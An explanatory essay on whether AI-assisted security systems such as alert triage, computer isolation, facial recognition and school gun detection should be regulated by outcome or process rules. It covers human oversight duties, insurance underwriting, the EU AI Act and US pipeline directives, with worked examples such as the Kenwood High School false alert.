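# Regulating AI in security by outcomes or by process, and proving human oversight to insurers

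## What do AI security systems do, and what is the human's part?

An AI-assisted security system uses artificial intelligence to detect, judge or respond to threats to computers, premises or people. Companies and public bodies buy these systems because networks and cameras produce far more signals than their staff can review. The provider makes or sells the system. The deployer, which may be a school district, a police force or a hospital, uses it and usually assigns a person, the overseer, to supervise it. Lawmakers can set the results the system must achieve (an outcome rule) or the steps its users must follow (a process rule), and the step they require most often is human supervision. How much the overseer can do about a mistake varies considerably between uses.

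### Sorting alerts

A security operations centre is the team that watches an organisation's computers for signs of attack. Detection software alerts the team when, for example, someone tries hundreds of passwords in a row. The vast majority of alerts involve no threat that requires action, according to *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026). A first-level analyst takes an alert, searches the organisation's logs for related events, then dismisses the alert or escalates it for a fuller investigation.

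AI can now do much of the work of reviewing security alerts. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) includes a small example program that adds to each alert the importance of the affected machine and any threat-database records on the file or address involved. A language model then decides whether to escalate or close the alert and gives its reasons. On invented alerts, the model escalated an attack on a critical web server and closed an odd-looking request from an automated software-building system. The program could only read data, and it logged every decision.

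What the analyst sees depends on the system's design. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), a field study in a working operations centre, describes an AI companion that gathered evidence from several systems and drafted the report. The analyst made the final decision and could ignore the draft and investigate by hand. *CORTEX* (2025) mentions another kind of tool, which imitates analysts' past actions, closing harmless alerts itself and passing on critical ones. An analyst using such a tool sees only the alerts it passes on, and will not find a wrongly closed alert unless somebody reviews the closed ones.

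A single false alarm wastes a few minutes, but large numbers of them make real alarms easy to miss. *CORTEX* cites the breach at the retailer Target, which happened even though a vendor's tools had raised alerts. A missed intruder can stay for months, and IBM's 2025 figure for the time to identify and contain a breach was 241 days. The May 2026 survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* concluded that the evidence did not yet support leaving security-critical decisions in these centres to AI alone.

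### Isolating a computer

When an alert looks like a real intrusion, the security team often isolates the computer. The team blocks the computer's network connections, usually keeping one open for its own use, so that the intruder cannot move to other machines. *AgentSOC* (2026) describes a design in which AI ranks the possible responses by a score that combines how well each would contain the attack, how much it would disrupt the business and what it would cost to carry out. A person overseeing such a system sees a proposed action and the reasons for it, and can approve it, reject it or choose something milder, such as locking one user's account.

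A missed threat can let malicious software spread from one machine to hundreds. A false alarm takes a working computer away from its user. Losing an accounts department laptop for an hour is an annoyance, but losing the workstation a hospital uses to read brain scans could delay treatment.

In an example with invented figures, a hospital group's AI proposes isolating a computer 1,000 times a month, and 20 of those proposals are wrong because nobody has attacked the computer. The overseer sees about 33 proposals a day and a wrong one about every day and a half, with 49 right proposals for each wrong one. The 1,000 proposals do not include compromised computers that the AI has not detected, and nobody at the hospital group knows at the time how many of those there are.

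### Matching faces

Police match faces in two ways. Retrospective matching starts with a picture of a suspect, which may come from a security camera, phone or doorbell. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, software in the UK compares the picture with the more than 16.5 million facial records in the Police National Database and lists the most similar. Before any arrest, a trained operator compares the faces by eye and passes any match to an investigating officer, who, according to the UK government, reviews it alongside the other evidence.

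His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary, which inspects police forces, reported in November 2026 that some investigators did not know that a facial recognition match is only a lead and needs further enquiries before anyone acts on it. In a few cases, officers had relied too heavily on matches. The inspectors also found that the algorithm wrongly flags people from ethnic minorities more often, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026), which relays a Guardian report. A false match can lead police to arrest an innocent person, while a missed match can leave a suspect unidentified.

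In live matching, cameras scan the faces of passers-by in a public place, and software compares each face with a watchlist. A similarity score above a chosen threshold triggers an alert, and an officer then compares the two pictures and decides whether to approach the person. A higher threshold produces fewer false alerts but more missed faces. POST found that 13 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales used live matching by March 2026. The UK government's *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* gives an example of what a deployer can log. Over three days at the port of Holyhead, one camera with a threshold of 0.64 and a watchlist of 1,942 people scanned 2,038 faces and produced no alerts. The record has no column for people on the watchlist whom the camera failed to recognise. According to a UK government factsheet, police destroy the watchlist after each operation. This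 protects privacy but makes it hard to count missed matches later.

The errors that police count can look large or small depending on whether they are measured against faces scanned or alerts raised. Western Australia Police scanned 1,380,882 faces in a five-month trial that ended in 2026. They made 122 arrests and counted nine incorrect alerts, an error rate of 0.00065% by their calculation, which Civil Liberties Australia disputes, according to Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial* (2026). Radar Digital's *Facial recognition in Australia* (2026) points out that the system raised only 292 alerts, so 3.08% of them were wrong. The percentage of alerts that were wrong is the useful figure for an officer deciding whether to stop somebody. In all nine cases, officers approached the wrong person but did not arrest them.

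### Detecting weapons on camera

Gun detection software examines video from ordinary security cameras for objects shaped like firearms. According to Matthews (2026) in *What is Omnilalert?*, the version that Omnilert sells to schools sends each alert above a set threshold first to the company's own monitoring staff and then to school security personnel, who see video and an enlarged image and decide whether to involve the police. The *October 28, 2025 Staff & Community Update* (2025) from Baltimore County Public Schools, an Omnilert customer, differs slightly in that it mentions only the district's own safety staff, who validate or cancel each alert and call the police only if they validate it.

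The district published that account after an incident at Kenwood High School on October 20, 2025. At 7:04 p.m. the software flagged a student holding a bag of crisps. By 7:06 the reviewers had looked at the image and cancelled the alert. At 7:17 the principal, who had not noticed the cancellation, reported the alert to the school's police officer, and at 7:23 the first patrol arrived. Eight officers came, several with guns drawn, and handcuffed and searched four boys, according to the lawsuit described in Simpson (2026), *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*.

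The overseers caught the mistake within two minutes, but this made no difference to the boys. Maryland's inspector general for education investigated why, and The Banner, a Baltimore newspaper, reported the findings. Fifteen people had received the notification. The principal had opened it on a phone and enlarged the picture, which can cause a user to miss the text message announcing a cancellation. The district said the principal received alerts only for awareness and had no role in judging them.

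The inspector general found that fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts the district had received since 2023 required a police response. A reviewer there learns to expect false alarms, unlike the overseer in the hospital example, who learns to expect correct proposals. The consequences of a false alarm also depend on how people respond. A Florida middle school went into lockdown after the software misidentified a clarinet as a gun (OECD, *AI Weapon Detector Triggers False Lockdown at Florida School*, 2025).

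In January 2025 a student at Antioch High School in Nashville shot another student dead in the cafeteria, wounded others and killed himself. Omnilert's weapon-detection software raised no alert before the shooting, so an overseer had nothing to approve or cancel. A district spokesperson said the shooter was too far from the cameras, according to Axios' *Nashville reels after shooting at Antioch High School* (2025). Omnilert told WPLN News, a Nashville broadcaster, that the district had put the software on only about a quarter of the school's cameras, and that the one such camera in the cafeteria pointed elsewhere.

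### Approving, monitoring and setting limits

The hospital group could give its overseer any of three jobs. One is approval before action, which engineers call a human in the loop. No computer goes offline until a person agrees, and the overseer makes 1,000 decisions a month. Manheim and Homewood (2025) warn in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that this oversight can be superficial. If the organisation has built the process so that the person only confirms what the AI has already decided, the process is essentially automatic. They think a good design is possible, but that the deployer has to show that its own system works.

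With a human on the loop, the AI isolates computers at once while a person watches and can reverse its actions afterwards. All 20 wrong isolations now happen, and the damage depends on how long each one lasts. According to Manheim and Homewood, this arrangement fails if harm occurs before a person can understand the situation and react. An hour offline may be tolerable for a laptop but not for a machine in an operating theatre.

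A human above the loop doesn't handle individual cases, but sets limits beforehand and reviews the totals each month. The limits might allow the AI to isolate office laptops but never operating theatre equipment. The totals can show that most of the wrong isolations hit one type of scanner, a pattern that someone judging cases one by one might never notice, but they come too late to help the patients already affected. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight of aggregate data, and adds a compliance layer in which staff enforce legal and contractual duties. One person may fill several of these roles, and a hospital can mix them, for example by requiring approval for isolating clinical machines and reviewing other isolations afterwards. In any of these roles, automation bias, the tendency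 to accept an automated output even against other evidence, can make the oversight ineffective.

### Oversight and control

Manheim and Homewood think that laws and standards confuse control with oversight. Control happens before or during operation and aims to prevent failures. Oversight happens afterwards, or at the level of policy, and aims to detect failures, repair them or give people a reason to avoid the next one. In the hospital, the software lock on theatre equipment is control, and so is a person's refusal to approve an isolation. The monthly review is oversight. It can prevent future errors only if somebody then changes the lock, the threshold or the procedure, which is why Manheim and Homewood hold that preventive oversight always requires control.

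The distinction between control and oversight is less firm than the definitions suggest. Manheim and Homewood describe "active oversight" that happens in real time, and they concede that the work of an inspector at the end of an automated factory line counts as control or oversight depending on where management draws the edge of the system. Gaube and colleagues use "oversight" more broadly to mean monitoring a system and intervening when necessary, including stopping a single output. Legal usage is closer to theirs. An oversight mandate, a legal or contractual duty to have a person supervise an AI system, may require that person to monitor, approve, override or stop it.

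Both papers set much the same practical requirements. The person must be able to notice a failure and have the power to act on it. The Kenwood reviewers noticed the error and had the authority to cancel the alert, but they could not control the other people who received it.

### Who can see what

Whether anyone can check these things later depends on who holds the records. The provider knows how its software works and how it performs across many customers, but may never learn what happened after an alert at a particular site. The deployer has the fullest view, since it can log each alert, each decision and the outcome. But Manheim and Homewood note that firms have an incentive to hide failures, or at least not to search for them aggressively. The overseer sees one case at a time, on a screen the deployer supplies.

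Outsiders see less. A regulator, the public authority that enforces the rules, mostly works from what deployers report and what it can demand after an incident. An auditor, who examines the system independently, can learn more if the records exist. Maryland's inspector general could not confirm that school administrators had received in-person Omnilert training, because nobody produced attendance logs. An insurer sees the application form, any further evidence it requests, and its other customers' claims. The injured person usually sees least. According to the complaint, the Kenwood students got their explanation from a remark between officers. A patient whose scan was late might never learn that the hospital's AI had disconnected a computer.

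Under an insurance policy, the insurer takes a payment, the premium, and promises to cover certain losses. The firm first fills in an application describing its business, past losses and precautions. The insurer then decides whether to cover the risk, at what price and on what conditions, which is called underwriting. The policy sets out which losses are covered, the most the insurer will pay and how much of each loss the firm must bear first. An exclusion removes a kind of loss, and an endorsement adds a clause that widens or narrows the cover. Most such policies run for a year, so the insurer can change the terms at renewal. Some cover pays for the firm's own losses, such as the cost of restoring its computers, and liability cover pays what the firm owes to other people. After a loss, the firm notifies the insurer, whose claims staff check that the policy covers the event, that no exclusion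 applies and that the firm met its conditions and told the truth in its application. If the hospital group wrote that a person approves every isolation, but its logs show the AI acting alone at night, the insurer may have grounds to refuse the claim.

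## Should the rules set outcomes or processes?

A hospital group that tells its insurer "a person approves every isolation" has described a step in its process, but not how many attacks it stops or how many healthy computers it cuts off by mistake. A process rule would require that step, while an outcome rule would set targets for those two numbers.

### Three kinds of rule

US rules on the physical safety of pipelines include both approaches, and Dempsey (2022), in *Cybersecurity Regulation*, takes an example of each from a 2018 report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. The process rule concerns corrosion. A low-voltage electric current protects steel pipes from corrosion under a wide range of conditions, so the regulator requires every operator to install this protection. The outcome rule, which sets a measurable result and leaves the means to the firm,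 concerns pressure. How much pressure a pipe can bear depends on the type of steel, the thickness of the wall and the method of manufacture, so the regulator gives a formula for the maximum safe pressure and lets designers choose the materials.

Farmers' ploughs and builders' diggers also rupture buried pipes. The danger depends on what lies near each pipe, so the regulator requires each operator to write and carry out its own damage prevention programme. This is a management rule, which is still a type of process rule because the operator must have a programme. But the operator decides whether the programme relies on patrols, protective casings or warnings to the public.

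Officials who write a rule requiring a particular step must know beforehand that the step works for everyone the rule covers. Compliance is then easy to check, because an inspector can see whether the current is on. With an outcome rule, officials don't need to know the remedy, but they must pick a number and find a way to measure it that firms cannot cheat. The US rule on child-resistant medicine caps, another of Dempsey's examples, requires a test on 200 children aged 42 to 51 months. At least 85% of them must fail to open the cap within five minutes, and at least 80% within ten. The manufacturer can choose any design, but the test instructions fill 13 pages and specify when the tester must tell the children that they may use their teeth. By choosing 85%, the regulator publicly accepted that some children would open the cap. Firms can also cheat the measurement, as Volkswagen did when it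 designed a device to defeat emissions tests.

Regulators can write a management rule without knowing the remedy or setting a numerical target, but enforcing it is harder. Someone has to judge whether a firm's plan is any good and whether the staff follow it. An official without the time or expertise to do that will check only that the plan exists. The National Academies warned that requiring management activities gives no assurance that they reduce the risk of a catastrophe.

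### The case for management rules

*Leashes, not guardrails*, a 2025 article by the law professor Coglianese and the computer scientist Crum, argues for governing AI mainly through management rules. The article starts from the variety of AI systems, which differ in design, training data and use. Many also change after release. A regulator who writes fixed requirements has to know in advance which designs are safe and what can go wrong with each. Firms know far more about this than officials do, though even firms are often surprised.

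Coglianese and Crum therefore want the law to make each firm list the ways its system could fail, test for them, document what it finds, monitor the system in use and correct it, then repeat the process. Regulators or outside auditors could inspect the records. Firms would have to keep managing the risk, much as somebody has to keep holding a leash for it to work, while a guardrail on a road protects drivers without anyone attending to it.

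Their evidence that management rules work comes from other fields. Toxic air pollution fell in US states that required factories to plan how to prevent it, and foodborne illness fell after food producers had to plan for hazards. These results are encouraging, but researchers know the planning helped because they could count emissions and illnesses afterwards, and there is much less to count in security.

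The argument from variety is also weaker for some security systems than for chatbots. In a companion piece, *Regulating Multifunctionality*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) accept that an outcome rule can suit an AI tool with one well-defined function, as long as someone can specify the problem and test for it. Gun detection software has one function, and a regulator could run it on a standard set of videos and count the guns it misses and the harmless objects it flags as guns. A language model that sorts alerts, writes reports and proposes isolations is much harder to test this way. If a firm gives the model a new task, the old test may not cover the new danger. Coglianese and Crum imagine a restaurant whose ordering system starts answering customers' questions about life-threatening allergies.

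Even for a narrow tool, testing the software covers only part of what can fail. At Kenwood High School, armed police came even though reviewers had already cancelled the false alert. No accuracy test would have found that fault, but a duty to plan for and rehearse cancelled alerts might have.

### The case for outcome rules

Since 1993 US presidents have told federal agencies to prefer outcome rules where feasible. *The Most Important Principle for AI Regulation*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, applies this preference to AI. R Street objects to rules about the data, models and code inside an AI system. It argues that officials would be guessing at hypothetical harms, and that every required inspection would give somebody a chance to delay or block a useful product. It thinks regulators should care whether a system does its job and is generally safe, and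 should respond to actual evidence of harm, mostly with powers they already hold. In February 2023, for example, the US road safety regulator ordered a recall of Tesla's self-driving software, requiring an update to more than 300,000 vehicles.

R Street's list of existing outcome regulation does not fully fit its principle. The list begins with the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST, which is voluntary guidance on managing risk. Coglianese and Crum cite the same framework as an example of the cycle of planning, checking and correcting that they recommend. A bigger problem for security is that harm can be harder to notice than a car crash. An intruder who copies a hospital's records may go unnoticed for months, so a regulator who waits for evidence of harm could wait a long time.

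Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, prefers outcomes for a different reason. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, object that management rules let the wrong people make the most important decision, which is how much risk to accept. Clark is a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. The version of the European Union's AI Act they examined, which was still a proposal, required firms to manage risk without saying how much was acceptable. Firms and private standards bodies would decide instead, although citizens cannot vote them out and cannot always read what they write. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for 14 AI standards, under a licence that forbade them to share the texts.

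Their remedy is a market in regulation, which Hadfield (2026) sets out in more detail in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*. The government chooses the outcome, for instance that self-driving cars must have fewer accidents than human drivers. It then licenses private regulators, which compete to devise technical requirements that would achieve this outcome. Every firm in the industry must sign up with one of them and follow its requirements. The government checks whether each private regulator's customers achieve the outcome, and suspends or withdraws that regulator's licence if they do not. Insurers are obvious candidates for a role like this.

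This approach is attractive because officials need to supervise only a few private regulators, which have a commercial reason to invent better tests. But these regulators also have an incentive to go easy on their customers. Hadfield responds that a private regulator would lose its whole market if it lost its licence, but that threat works only if the government can tell that the outcome has got worse.

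### Starting with principles

A lawmaker who cannot yet choose a measurable target or a required step could begin with a general principle. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, recommend this for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. They distinguish principles, which are general requirements such as "AI systems should be safe and secure", from rules, which are specific requirements such as an order to test a model by a named protocol. The safety principle mentions a result but gives an inspector nothing to measure, so it is not an outcome rule in the sense used here.

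Schuett and colleagues would begin mostly with principles, because the risks are poorly understood and many safety practices are new. They also think it is much easier to judge a company's safety practices than to prescribe them. Regulators and outside experts would watch closely how developers comply. A developer might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its system is safe enough, and some officials might work permanently in the developers' offices. As good practice emerges and officials gain expertise, more specific rules would replace the principles.

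Some of this applies well to security. Security specialists already know that locking accounts after repeated wrong passwords makes guessing harder, so a regulator can make that a rule now. Nobody knows nearly as much about how many alerts one overseer can judge properly in an hour. But Schuett and colleagues assume that the regulated companies can cope with legal uncertainty, since only a handful of rich firms build frontier systems. A school district that buys gun detection software is much less able to cope with it, and no regulator could put an official in every district's office. For such deployers, a specific rule, even an imperfect one, may be more useful than a principle they need a lawyer to interpret.

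Regulation sometimes moves from specific rules to general principles. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that US nuclear regulation began with concrete rules written by in-house experts and later moved towards principles. The pipeline rules described below took a similar path.

### Why security results are hard to measure

Suppose a regulator wants every hospital to keep its risk of a serious breach at 5% a year, and wants to catch hospitals whose risk is 10%. A hospital has a 95% chance of getting through a year without a breach if its risk is 5%, and a 90% chance if its risk is 10%. A year without a breach is therefore only about 1.06 times as likely at the safer hospital. If the regulator initially thought a hospital was equally likely to have either risk, a year without a breach would make it 51% confident that the risk was 5%.

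Ten years without a breach favour the lower risk by (0.95/0.90)¹⁰, about 1.7 to 1, which raises the regulator's confidence to 63%. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take 56 years without a breach. A breach is more informative, but it favours the higher risk by only 2 to 1. If half of all hospitals carried the lower risk and half the higher, a third of those that suffered a breach in a given year would be the safer ones, and a regulator that fined every hospital with a breach would often be punishing hospitals for bad luck.

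The real position is worse, because the arithmetic assumes that the risk stays the same for ten years. A hospital replaces much of its software over a decade, and attackers, unlike the children who test medicine caps, change their methods when defenders block the old ones. Luck also matters, since two hospitals may run the same faulty program and criminals may happen to find one of them first.

The calculation also assumes that hospitals notice their breaches. By IBM's figure, a breach takes 241 days to identify and contain, so many will be missing from the count for the year in which they began. A hospital with poor detection can report an excellent record, which may seem to get worse when its detection improves. Penalties based on reported breaches would strengthen the incentive Manheim and Homewood described for firms not to search too hard for their own failures.

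Counting breaches works much better across a whole sector. Among 1,000 hospitals, a 5% risk would produce about 50 breaches a year and a 10% risk about 100. If breaches are independent, chance typically shifts those totals by only seven to ten, so one year of complete reports could show which risk was closer to the truth. Breach counts can therefore help a government learn whether a rule works, even though they are weak evidence of whether a particular hospital obeys it. The same reasoning helps Hadfield's proposal, because a private regulator with 200 hospital customers could expect about 10 breaches a year at the lower risk and 20 at the higher. But a regulator's good record might only mean that careful hospitals had chosen it.

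Dempsey wants a federal Bureau of Cyber Statistics to collect reports of attacks and near misses and match them with the victims' defences. The United States does not yet have these reports. A 2022 law provides for organisations to report substantial incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, and the proposed rule under it would cover about 316,000 organisations. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026), the government missed its October 2025 deadline for the rule and had not finished it by June 2026. In September, Poireault (2026) reported in *US* that the rule was likely to move forward soon but that key details remained uncertain. The Coast Guard already has its own reporting rule, which defines an incident differently, so the two systems' totals may not match.

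### The US pipeline directives

In May 2021, Colonial Pipeline suffered a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. The company shut all 5,500 miles of its pipeline for almost a week. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees pipeline security as well as airport security, had relied on voluntary guidelines for pipelines. After the attack, it issued mandatory emergency directives to operators.

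The directive of July 2021 required many specific steps. Operators had to reset every password on their office systems by August 25 and every password on the equipment that runs the pipeline by November 23. They also had to install every security patch within 30 days of its release. Operators protested that this was impossible. Some had a point, since a patch can disrupt equipment that controls a working pipeline. The later version of the directive recognised this.

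TSA issued that version in July 2022, and government and industry praised it as "performance-based", the usual American term for an outcome rule. It covered only critical systems. Operators could set their own schedule for changing passwords, provided they documented other protections for any critical systems that missed it. They could also decide which patches were urgent, using their own method of ranking risks. TSA replaced a weekly antivirus scan with continuous monitoring and dropped a requirement to let only approved programs run.

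Dempsey objects that the new directive has almost no outcomes in it. It requires operators to reduce the risk from unpatched systems and document other protections, but does not set how much the risk must fall or how well the protections must work. The medicine cap rule, by contrast, would reject a cap that 16% of the children opened in five minutes. Dempsey observes that nobody seems ready to write a binding rule requiring a firm to keep out 85% of attackers. He considers the directive mostly a management rule, and a reasonable one, since he thinks cybersecurity needs a mixture of approaches. His complaint is about the label, which suggests that the government holds operators to a measured level of safety when it has no such measure.

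When TSA proposed a permanent rule in November 2024, it still described its directives as performance-based, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. TSA's *Revision of Agency Information Collection Activity under OMB Review* (2026) sets out what operators actually have to do. They must submit a cybersecurity plan for approval and then carry out every measure in it. They must also test their incident response plan at least once a year, submit a yearly plan for assessing their own security, and keep records for inspection. TSA expects about 100 respondents to spend a total of 80,231 hours a year on this and a related voluntary review, or around 800 hours each.

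The operator chooses its measures, but they become compulsory once TSA approves the plan. If an operator's plan said that a person must agree before AI disconnects a pump controller, this would become an oversight requirement for that operator alone. TSA could check whether the operator complied, but that would not show whether the person caught any mistakes.

The proposed rule, TSA's *Enhancing Surface Cyber Risk Management*, would make a similar system permanent and extend it. The Congressional Research Service counts 293 organisations in its scope, including 115 pipeline operators and 73 freight railways, and puts the cost at $2.14 billion over ten years. Most would have to compare their security with a target each year and have independent assessors check it, while the 71 bus companies would mainly have to report incidents. TSA had not finalised the rule by June 2026, and the Congressional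 Research Service thinks the Trump administration's push to deregulate could delay or narrow it. The emergency directives continue in the meantime. The current version runs until May 2, 2027, according to *TSA SD Pipeline-2021-02G The Coverage Map* (2026), a guide by the security vendor BlastWave.

### The UK framework and the payment card standard

Many British regulators of essential services, such as energy and water, use the Cyber Assessment Framework from the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority. It has 14 principles, which the Centre divides into more detailed "contributing outcomes". One such outcome is that an organisation's monitoring should let it identify security events in time. Assessors decide whether the organisation has achieved each outcome. The Centre gives them lists of good and bad signs to help, but warns them not to use these as a checklist.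 A regulator can demand more outcomes from a larger or more exposed organisation.

These outcomes describe the condition of the organisation. None of them is a number of breaches, and assessors have a lot of room to decide what "in time" means. By Dempsey's standard, the framework would not count as an outcome rule either. But it does direct assessors to consider whether the monitoring works, whereas a monitoring policy might be enough to satisfy a simple management rule. This requires assessors who can judge whether monitoring works, and two of them may disagree.

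The payment card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, offers another compromise. Businesses that handle card data must follow it under their contracts with banks and card companies. For most requirements, they can choose between a defined approach and a customised one. To prevent password guessing, for example, the defined approach requires a business to lock an account after no more than ten wrong attempts, for at least 30 minutes or until the user proves who they are. Under the customised approach, the business may use any method that stops an attacker from guessing a password by repeated attempts online. It must then document the method, analyse the risk and show evidence that the method works, and an assessor designs a test for it.

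This comes closer to a real outcome rule, because the assessor can test it by trying to guess passwords, without waiting for a breach. It works because the objective is so narrow. The standard also allows the customised approach only for businesses with a full outside assessment, so small shops that assess themselves have to follow the defined steps. That seems sensible, since a shop with no security staff gains little from the freedom to design its own defences. One weakness of the defined steps is that somebody has to pick the number of attempts allowed. Dempsey cites a set of US government security goals that recommends locking accounts after five wrong attempts, half the card industry's limit of ten.

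### Three ways to write an oversight duty

"Human oversight" can mean several different requirements. Hadfield and Clark ask, "oversight of what? When? And how?" A lawmaker could answer by requiring that a person approve each action, that a person be able to override the system, or that overseers stop a stated share of the system's wrong actions. For the hospital group, whose AI proposes 1,000 isolations a month of which 20 are wrong, the first rule would require a person to decide on all 1,000, the second would not require anyone to review them, and the third would require overseers to stop a stated share of the 20.

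**A person must approve.** This is a process rule, like the one in California's SB 833 on AI in critical infrastructure. If a system makes 1,000 proposals a month, an inspector can check compliance by looking for 1,000 approvals in the log. But unless the log records the time spent, it will look the same whether the overseer gave each proposal five minutes (83 hours a month) or five seconds (83 minutes). A hospital under pressure could also give the job to a receptionist on the night shift, or program the system to count 30 seconds without a response as approval. It could have a manager approve "all isolations above 90% confidence" once a year and call that a single action. A better explanation on the screen may not help. Hadfield and Clark cite early evidence that people are more inclined to trust a faulty recommendation when someone has explained the model to them, though they say the question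 needs much more research.

**A person must be able to override the system.** Article 14 of the EU's AI Act largely takes this approach. The duty suits systems that have to act within seconds, because they don't need to wait for a person's approval. An inspector can check that a stop button exists and that the overseer knows how to use it, but those checks don't show whether the overseer is paying attention. In Arizona in 2018, a self-driving test car killed a woman who was crossing the road at night. Coglianese and Crum recount that the car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but did not identify her as a pedestrian. The person in the driver's seat was supposed to take over if the system failed, but was allegedly watching television on a phone.

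A deployer can weaken this duty without removing the button. It can assign one overseer to 40 screens, require a senior manager's signature for every override, or question the judgement of staff who override too often. The records may not show any of this. An override rate (the share of the AI's outputs that overseers reject or change) close to zero could mean that the AI is very good or that nobody is checking its outputs.

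**A stated share of wrong actions must be stopped.** Under this outcome rule, the hospital might have to stop 90% of the wrong isolations, or 18 of the 20 in a typical month, by any method it chose. Wrong proposals are easier to count than breaches because they are far more common, but one month is still too short to measure the rate reliably. An overseer whose true catch rate is 90% would stop 16 or fewer out of 20 in about 13% of months. Over a year, with 240 wrong proposals, the measured rate would usually fall within four percentage points of the true one.

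The simplest way to cheat is to reject every proposal. This would stop every wrong isolation but leave intruders on the network in the 980 cases where the AI was right. The rule therefore also needs to limit how many correct proposals the overseer may refuse. Makers of medicine caps face a similar constraint, since adults have to be able to open them. A hospital could also adjust its AI to make more of the obvious mistakes that overseers catch easily, which would raise its score without preventing any more harm.

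Somebody also has to investigate computers after the event to decide which proposals were wrong. The hospital's own staff would do most of this work, and they have an interest in the answer. Seeded tests, which place known errors among the real cases, avoid part of this problem, but they don't cover threats that the AI never reports. At Antioch High School, the software raised no alert before the shooting, so a school under this rule would have recorded no wrong action that its overseers had failed to stop.

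## Which laws require human oversight of these systems?

If the hospital group tells its insurer that a person approves every isolation, it is probably promising more than any law requires. The European Union's AI Act broadly requires human oversight, but this requirement does not apply until December 2027 and will exclude most software that only defends computers. California's legislature considered a stricter rule but did not pass it. Cybersecurity laws mostly place duties on a firm's managers, not on the staff who monitor its systems.

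### What the AI Act asks of the provider

The AI Act's oversight duties cover only the systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the product, tell the deployer which ones to take, or do both. For example, a company that sells face-matching software might display both pictures at full size and specify in its instructions how long an operator may work without a break.

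The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, override it in a particular case and stop it safely. The provider must also enable the overseer to "remain aware" of automation bias. A passage of the Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, adds that the system should, where appropriate, have built-in limits that it cannot override. Manheim and Homewood would call those limits control rather than oversight.

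Article 14 uses the word "effectively" but sets no number, so an inspector has no threshold to test against like the 85% in the medicine cap rule. The duty on automation bias is especially easy to meet on paper, since a provider can put a warning in the training material. An overseer can remember that warning and still accept a wrong match.

### Two people for a face match

Article 14 is much more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching the faces in a crowd against a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't cover systems that only check that someone is who they claim to be, such as a face scanner on an office door.

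When one checker wrongly confirms a match, the other often will too, because both look at the same blurred picture and perhaps at the same similarity score. Suppose each checker wrongly confirms one false match in ten. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would confirm the same false match once in a hundred, so the actual rate will be higher. The Act requires separate checks but does not expressly forbid the second checker from seeing the first one's answer.

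The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A police force can't exempt itself without such a law, but governments may drop the second check even where a false match can lead to an arrest. A shop or stadium that is allowed to match faces under data protection law gets no such exemption.

In British live matching, one officer compares the two pictures before approaching anyone. The UK is outside the EU, where police could rarely use live matching at all. The European Commission's *AI Act* prohibits police from using real-time biometric identification in public places, with narrow exceptions such as searching for a kidnapping victim.

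### What the deployer must staff and record

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend it if there is reason to think it endangers people's health, safety or rights. After a serious incident, the deployer must immediately inform the provider and then the authorities. A deployer that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

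The Act leaves most practical decisions to the deployer. It sets no limit on how many screens one person may watch and no minimum time for a decision. *Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal* (2022) criticised the original proposal for putting little emphasis on overseers' responsibilities. The final Act describes the kind of person the deployer must choose, but it still doesn't explain how that person should judge a match.

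Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for a period that suits its purpose, and for at least six months. Six months could be too short for a dispute. If guards eject a shopper because of a false match and the shopper sues a year later, a shop that kept only six months of logs may have deleted the record of who confirmed the match and how quickly.

Police who use AI to search recorded images for a suspect must also get authorisation from a judge, or from an authority whose decisions a court can review, either beforehand or within 48 hours. They don't need it for a first identification of a suspect based on objective facts linked to the offence. They must record every use in the police file and report on their use each year. They may not rely solely on a match to make a decision with adverse legal effects on a person. Inspectors in Britain found that some investigators did not know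 a match was only a lead, and such a rule would at least have put that point into law there.

### Why most cyber defence falls outside

A system can be high-risk under the Act either because it is part of a regulated product that needs an outside safety assessment, such as a medical device, or because it serves one of the uses listed in Annex III. The list includes remote biometric identification, several police uses and the safety components of critical infrastructure. Critical infrastructure here means digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

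The exemption for cyber defence appears in the AI Act's preamble. *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* (ai-act-law.eu) states that components "intended to be used solely for cybersecurity purposes" should not qualify as safety components. Safety components, such as water pressure monitors, directly protect the physical infrastructure or people's health and safety.

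Article 14 therefore does not seem to apply to the hospital group's isolation software, even though a wrong isolation could disconnect a machine that a surgeon is using. Hospitals are not on the infrastructure list anyway, and the software is not part of a medical device.

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives draft examples that show how odd the boundary of the high-risk category can be. Cameras, radar and drone controls that protect the perimeter of an electricity site are high-risk, but software that watches the grid's communication networks for hackers is not. Gun detection in a school would probably not be high-risk either, because the software looks for objects instead of identifying people, and a school is not listed infrastructure. The same software could be high-risk if it guarded a power station's fence.

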